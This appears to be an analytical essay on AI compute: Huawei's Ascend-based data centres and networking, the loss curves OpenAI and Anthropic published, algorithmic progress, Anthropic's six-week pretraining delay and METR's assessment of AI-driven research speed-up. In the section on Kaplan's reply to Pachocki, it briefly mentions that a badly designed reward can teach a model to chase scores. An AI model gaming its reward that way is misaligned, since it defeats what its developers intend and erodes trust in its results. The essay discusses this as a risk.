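Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers and are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

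The images also showed signs of which buildings were running. Vapour rose above one cooling tower, and coloured traces showed that some fans were turning. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the IT power of these three buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the district.

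Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI used its estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after they were sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI estimates that together they equal 81,000 H100s in computing power, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

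Assumptions about which chips a data centre uses can greatly change the estimate of its computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a revision on 6 November cut the estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The site's estimated power hardly changed, but Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were there.

The 7% figure uses Colossus 2's size in June. Colossus 2 kept growing, and by late November Horinger's share had fallen to 5.5%.

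The table adds the largest Alibaba site that Epoch AI has found, a bigger Huawei-based site that ByteDance may own, and an American site with Nvidia's B200 chips. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Coreweave Helios* (2026).

| Site | Main chip | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
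| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 190 |
| CoreWeave Helios | Nvidia B200 | 160,000 | 132 MW | 1,210 |

Alibaba's site draws as much power as Horinger but has only 40% of Horinger's computing power, because it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip whose arithmetic speed Nvidia cut to comply with US export rules. The H20 kept its fast memory, so it is better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. But Huawei's chip gives Chinese companies far more arithmetic per watt than the H20 does. The American site gets 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Horinger.

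Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt at all four sites, so they do not show whether Huawei's chips are cheap or expensive.

### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up domain, more than five times as many as in Nvidia's rack. This is vertical scaling, but Huawei achieves it by adding chips rather than improving them.

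The CloudMatrix system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold the switches that connect the chips. The racks are too far apart for fast copper links, so Huawei connects them with optical ones. These require 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system with Nvidia's GB200 rack, which was on sale at the same time. It puts the CloudMatrix's power draw at 4.1 times the rack's, or about 490 kilowatts if the rack draws 120. The memory figures below follow from *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these systems, which lists 128 gigabytes of memory per Huawei chip, read at 3.2 terabytes per second.

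| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit FLOP per second | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 13.4 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory speed | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | 490 kW | 120 kW | 4.1 |

Dividing arithmetic speed by power gives the compute per watt:

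**CloudMatrix: 3.0 × 10^17 / 490,000 ≈ 6.1 × 10^11 FLOP per second per watt**

**GB200 rack: 1.8 × 10^17 / 120,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt**

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia racks with the same arithmetic speed, the same ratio as between Horinger and the American site. But electricity is a small part of the cost. The Nvidia racks would draw about 200 kilowatts, 290 fewer than the CloudMatrix. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs about $200,000 a year. If each of the CloudMatrix's 384 chips costs $20,000, the chips alone cost $7.7 million.

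The large domain suits mixture-of-experts models. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 with its experts spread over 320 dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips), one expert per die. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds per token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

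The output at 50 milliseconds, relative to the chips' rated arithmetic speed, was higher than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This suggests Huawei's network can keep hundreds of weak chips busy. But most of the paper's authors work for Huawei, and they did not compare the system with a GB200 rack.

### From 384 chips to 8,192

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, and Huawei planned to ship it in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI rates the 950DT at about half an H100, less than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei got many of the 910C's dies from the Taiwanese company TSMC by evading export controls. For the 950 series, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Huawei also made the dies about 40% smaller, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. But the 950DT has faster memory and links than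 the 910C, and it can do 4-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's chips have improved much faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic per chip to grow from about 7 times with the B300 to 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin chips replace the B300. At that ratio, a SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as a Vera Rubin rack but 6.5 times the arithmetic speed. Huawei needed about 230 chips to match a GB200 rack in 16-bit arithmetic, and needs about 1,260 to match a Vera Rubin rack in 4-bit arithmetic. It has fallen less far behind in memory speed, and the SuperPoD reads its memory about 21 times as fast as the Vera Rubin rack.

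The power gap is likely to grow too. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building will open in early 2028 with about 76,000 of the new chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. That is about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than a quarter of what the American site gets from its B200s.

A domain this large also no longer works like a single machine. In the CloudMatrix and in Nvidia's racks, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. The SuperPoD has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per group and eight groups, and data for a distant chip has to cross links that many other chips share. Huawei advertises a speed equivalent to 1 terabyte per second each way for every chip, but this is how fast a chip can send data into the network. A distant chip may receive it much more slowly, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much more slowly.

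Expert parallelism can work well on such a system if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. The SuperPoD therefore falls between vertical and horizontal scaling, and its performance depends heavily on the software.

### Do export controls push China towards more chips?

The essay *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* argues that Huawei is trying to make up for the weakness of each chip by connecting many of them. Huawei has a clear reason to do this, because export controls prevent it from buying better chips, but it can make network equipment itself and China has plenty of electricity. Patel and colleagues report that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

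In 2022 Nvidia announced a domain of 256 H100s with optical links, then decided not to produce it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted similar drawbacks three years later, which supports the argument that export controls pushed it to build large domains. But export controls cannot be the only reason for building them, since Google faces none and builds even larger ones.

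Networking also does not increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be 0.88 million H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei has announced a cluster of 64 SuperPoDs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). The cluster would need 524,000 chips of the 950DT model, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

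The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. It breaks down Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone:

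**2026: 73 (usable memory) × 2.7 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 200**

**2028: 11 (usable memory) × 9 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 100**

More high-bandwidth memory will let Huawei make many more chips, but by 2028 the weakness of those chips will account for almost half of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between Huawei and Nvidia in total computing power produced. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get in China in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

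At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. Both chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, so the 950DT could be competitive for generating tokens, where memory is often the limit. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap larger.

### Spending for independence

Companies that can choose freely usually buy Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still do so when they can. State policy helps sustain spending on domestic alternatives. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030. That is about $59 billion a year, a little more than OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026.

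Commercial pressure weakens when customers stop paying enough to cover the cost of new chips. A government that wants independence from American suppliers can keep paying, because it values having its own chips even when they cost more. Strong demand in China makes commercial and political pressure hard to separate at present. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot supply enough at home.

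National rivalry also shapes American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, opposes looser export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. It estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the controls make China spend more on chips and networks while leaving its developers with less compute than they could have bought. The controls therefore put strong pressure on China to invest, but for now they probably don't make its AI progress faster than open trade would.

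### Chinese models with less compute

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the gap in chips suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would match American models that year, even though the United States had far more chips. The best Chinese models are still some months behind. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a nearly fivefold difference. Since the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, developers with a fifth of the compute and the same methods would be roughly a year behind.

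Efficient algorithms may explain part of the difference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links China's scarcity of chips to methods and open models that need less compute. But Chinese developers can also train on the output of American models, and they rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China has cloud access to about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026, which is more than Huawei's entire output for the year.

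The success of Chinese models is weak evidence that large numbers of Huawei chips can replace Nvidia's in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. According to TechNode (2026), it now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only for inference. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, though Chinese developers would still have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Developers' own training records make it easier to judge how far better methods can make up for that shortage.

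## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves show about training compute

AI companies usually keep their training records secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic each published part of theirs in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures on 22 November, and Jared Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Both companies' losses reached new lows in 2026. Anthropic trained most of its models that year with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, so it is unclear how much a larger training run still reduces loss.

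### What the companies measured

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging over every token in a text gives the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity:

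**loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)**

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 100% adds 0.

GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Raschka's formula, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave the right token rose from 37% to 48% in four years.

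OpenAI measured loss on code from its own private codebase, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. Members of the GPT 4.5 team, quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, considered the codebase their best test text. Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan also gave the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reports. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up, which favours Claude somewhat.

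| Model | Year | Loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
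| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure. They would agree on loss limits and not train past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

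### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken six and a half years to fall from GPT-4o's level to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

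Scaling laws instead predict diminishing returns, so loss should fall by less each year if compute grows steadily. Unless the bend is a measurement artifact, something other than steady growth in compute must have caused it.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one makes longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have made the curve look too flat before 2026.

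Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open models on code, web text and other material, and got much the same results on all three. That weakens the objection, although OpenAI's training data may differ from the open models'.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied all the accumulated improvements at once, and then used its spare compute for one or more larger runs. There was time for this, because five or six months passed between the resulting model and GPT-6.2, and outsiders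 usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

Anthropic's loss curve gives gw some support, because it bends much less than OpenAI's. Claude's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's best internal model had reached 0.225, a decline of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This comparison exaggerates the change, because internal models are newer than released ones. If new methods or AI research agents had sped up pretraining equally everywhere, Anthropic's loss should have turned down as sharply as OpenAI's. However, Anthropic's loss could have begun to fall faster before April, since it had stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025.

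### GPT-4.5, a larger run that disappointed

OpenAI had already tried a much larger training run with GPT-4.5. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said that each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold. The larger run lowered the loss from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.876 for GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher on AECI.

Reinforcement learning raised scores more. o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 scored 22 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5, since OpenAI could have given it the same reinforcement learning, though that would have cost far more on such an expensive model.

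GPT-4.5 also gives a rough idea of how much of the later fall in loss came from larger runs. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, about ten times the compute reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.876. At that rate of return, even with a floor of zero, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take:

**10^(ln(0.91/0.761) / ln(0.91/0.876)) ≈ 50,000 times GPT-4's compute**

That would be about 10^30 FLOP, while the largest known run used 5 × 10^26. Small errors in the losses change this estimate a lot, and the new tokeniser could have caused such an error. But no plausible correction brings the estimate down to what OpenAI could have afforded in 2026, so most of the improvement since GPT-4.5 must have come from better methods and data.

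Kaplan argues against Pachocki's proposal by pointing out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. A limit could also push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Developers would still have their chips, so a limit on pretraining alone would mainly change what they used them for.

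### Can reinforcement learning keep paying off?

Ord has argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. In reinforcement learning, it may generate tens of thousands of tokens to attempt a task and get feedback only on whether it succeeded. Improvements therefore take a lot of computation, and further improvements take many times more.

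At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little increase in total training compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. A comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, made while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in compute, similarly argued that if the gains stopped once it had caught up, they would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

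So far the gains have lasted longer than that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. These measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

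A related worry is that reasoning models improve mostly by using more computation on each answer, which customers have to pay for every time. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. One way to check is to compare growth in the cost of running the models with growth in the length of the tasks they can complete. If costs double more slowly than task length, higher spending cannot be the whole explanation.

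The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that each company's progress sped up once and stayed faster. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both then held fairly steady. On this account, Anthropic sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived late there, not because AI agents were speeding up the research.

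A faster trend that holds for two years is evidence against the prediction that the gains would soon run out. It doesn't refute Ord's argument about cost, because OpenAI's loss also started falling quickly in 2026, so reinforcement learning no longer had to produce all the progress. Ivanov's open models make it possible to roughly separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. At a fixed pretraining loss, their ability still rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, roughly half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining loss.

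### Leading models from runs under 10^26 FLOP

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that outsiders often overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. At 40% of peak speed, the chips that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days.

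Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Opus 5.5, for example, is smaller than Fable 5.2 but had a lower loss than Fable 5 had three months earlier. Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

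This has several possible explanations. Large runs may matter less than they used to. Better methods may help mainly in large runs, so that progress credited to clever researchers also depended on big clusters. Or compute may matter most before the final run, in the experiments that find better methods. The last explanation is closest to what Kaplan says, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of compute.

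Nesov cautions against drawing strong conclusions about large runs. A claim about "most" Claude models could leave out the Fable and Mythos models, which are the largest. In a reply to backslashN, he guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that new methods in 2026 had the same effect as about tripling compute. By those estimates, a company would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. He expects Anthropic's next large run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic still thinks it is worth paying for a run five times the size of Fable 5's.

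The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and some of the strongest models could fall below it. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

### Methods that pay off mainly at scale

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated this progress from hundreds of published models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report that this estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. They then tried to identify the sources of that gain.

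Researchers trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of architecture, reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain was therefore absent at small scale.

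Next they compared LSTMs and transformers at different scales. LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, process a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, can use every earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute for either model. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gave transformers a 77-fold advantage.

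The other gain that depended on scale came from a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. By extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement:

**352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360**

On a logarithmic scale, transformers and the better division of compute account for 88% of this. Growth in compute may therefore have produced much of what earlier studies counted as steady progress in methods. This also means the companies with the most compute benefited most from new methods.

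The experiments used models of at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. They also conflict with the 2024 study, which looked for methods whose advantage grows with scale and found the effect negligible. But that study relied on historical models, whose compute grew over the same years as their methods improved, and the two effects are hard to separate in such data. The controlled comparison of LSTMs and transformers is more convincing on this point.

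Data may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues guessed that better data gave at most a threefold gain and left it out of their total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the methods and public data sets of different years. At only 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while better models helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. They judged models by easy benchmarks instead of loss, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer doesn't seem to need a huge cluster to benefit from better data, although producing that data can take a lot of compute.

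Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many methods depend on scale but thinks this matters less for current forecasts. A comparison with LSTMs covers years in which compute grew enormously. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, which would leave much less growth in compute to mistake for better methods, and asks the companies to publish the data.

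### What slower growth in compute would do

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two simple formulas to show what is at stake. C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute:

**methods work at any scale: C = A × T**

**methods need scale: C = min(A, T) × T**

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Under the first formula, making the methods ten times as good makes the model ten times as capable. Under the second, it adds nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use even its existing methods, but ten times the compute would make the model a hundred times as capable. The second formula is deliberately extreme, but it shows how a shortage of compute could hold back progress even if AI agents produced many good ideas.

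Parker Whitfill and co-authors forecast that slower growth in compute could delay the arrival of AI agents that handle very long tasks by years. In their model, investment in compute also pays for research into better methods, so the length of the tasks agents can do grows in proportion to the growth of compute.

The size of the effect depends on how closely improvement in methods follows growth in compute. Suppose training compute now grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, and compute growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year. If methods keep improving at the same rate, progress on a logarithmic scale continues at 74% of its old speed. If improvement in methods slows in proportion, progress continues at 57%.

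Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2026 with most runs below 10^26 FLOP, which makes it hard to believe that progress depends on the size of the final run alone. But the forecast could still be right about total compute, which kept growing and which companies could use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

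### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to protect its model weights better and to work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. The delay was a small test of how strongly investment in compute discourages a developer from pausing.

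The delay applied to one training run. Smaller-scale research and service to customers continued, and Anthropic's staff also had an internal model that scored 6.9 points higher on AECI than Fable 5.2. Chips set aside for the run could do other useful work in the meantime, so Anthropic lost far less by waiting than it would have if the chips had sat idle.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind Larsen and Dean's proposal, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. This is plausible because those capabilities don't depend only on a new base model. While they wait, researchers can keep improving data, reinforcement learning and the design of the next run, and what they learn makes the delayed model better.

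Larsen and Dean expect their proposed cap on capabilities research to cause about a year's delay. This estimate and the earlier one are both imprecise, and both come from models built by people who favour stronger limits than a short delay. But they differ so much that what a company does with all its compute probably matters much more than when it starts one run.

The pressure to keep training did not stop Anthropic from pausing, but it chose a pause that left most of its research running. The episode can't show whether Anthropic would accept a delay that put it well behind its competitors.

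### Catching up with unused hardware

A delayed developer can also make up time by training faster later. If the postponed run would have taken 100 days and Anthropic waited 42 days to start it, Anthropic would have to complete it in 58 days, 1.7 times as fast, to finish on the original date.

A company that starts a run six weeks late can recover some of the delay because its compute and methods improve while it waits. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it has 11% more after six weeks. If its methods improve threefold a year, it needs 12% less compute for the same result. Together these gains would shorten a 100-day run to about 79 days, recovering half of the delay. The company could recover the rest by giving the run a larger share of its chips. If the run takes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, finishing in 100 days would need about 36% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of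 2025. Finishing in 58 days, which would recover the full six weeks, would need about 62%. Anthropic has added chips since then, so the actual shares would be lower.

A longer pause would allow a larger jump in training compute afterward. If developers stopped large runs for a year but kept buying chips, each could resume with a much larger run than its last one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn about this overhang, and gw believes OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 partly because it had accidentally built one up.

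OpenAI's experience also shows why catching up isn't automatic. According to gw, it had the hardware for larger pretraining runs about two years before it could make them work. More chips shorten a training run, though by less and less beyond the critical batch size, and they don't fix a faulty method. A developer that stopped its experiments along with its large runs would have the chips when it restarted, but would lack the results of the experiments it had skipped.

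## Research compute and the speed of research at Anthropic

Using chips for research can speed up AI development without making any training run larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the speedup to AI. Karthik Tadepalli replied on the forum LessWrong that much of it came from the chips Anthropic uses to test its researchers' ideas.

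### Many experiments at once

To test a new method, researchers can train a series of small models with it and another series without it, then compare the loss curves. If the method's advantage holds as the models grow, they try it on a larger model. At Anthropic, Ted Moskovitz leads a team that studies how to turn compute into better models. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

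Experiments suit horizontal scaling because they don't have to exchange results with one another. An experiment that takes 10^22 FLOP would finish in about 27 hours on 256 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and a site with 100,000 chips could run 390 such experiments at once. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, faults would stop a 256-chip run about once every eight days and a synchronous run across the whole site once every half hour. Different experiments can also use chips of different ages and in different places.

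A final run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Few research groups could think of 10,000 useful experiments and write the code for them, so the supply of researchers used to limit how many chips a developer could use well. AI agents loosen that limit because they can write the code for an experiment, run it, watch for faults and report the result while the researcher works on something else.

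### What METR found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it saw, among other things, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the scores of internal models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

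METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's index of model ability.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |

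METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many of the tests, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the first burst of progress in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". The speed-up therefore came mostly from people working with AI.

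Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to separate AI's contribution from that of compute.

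METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

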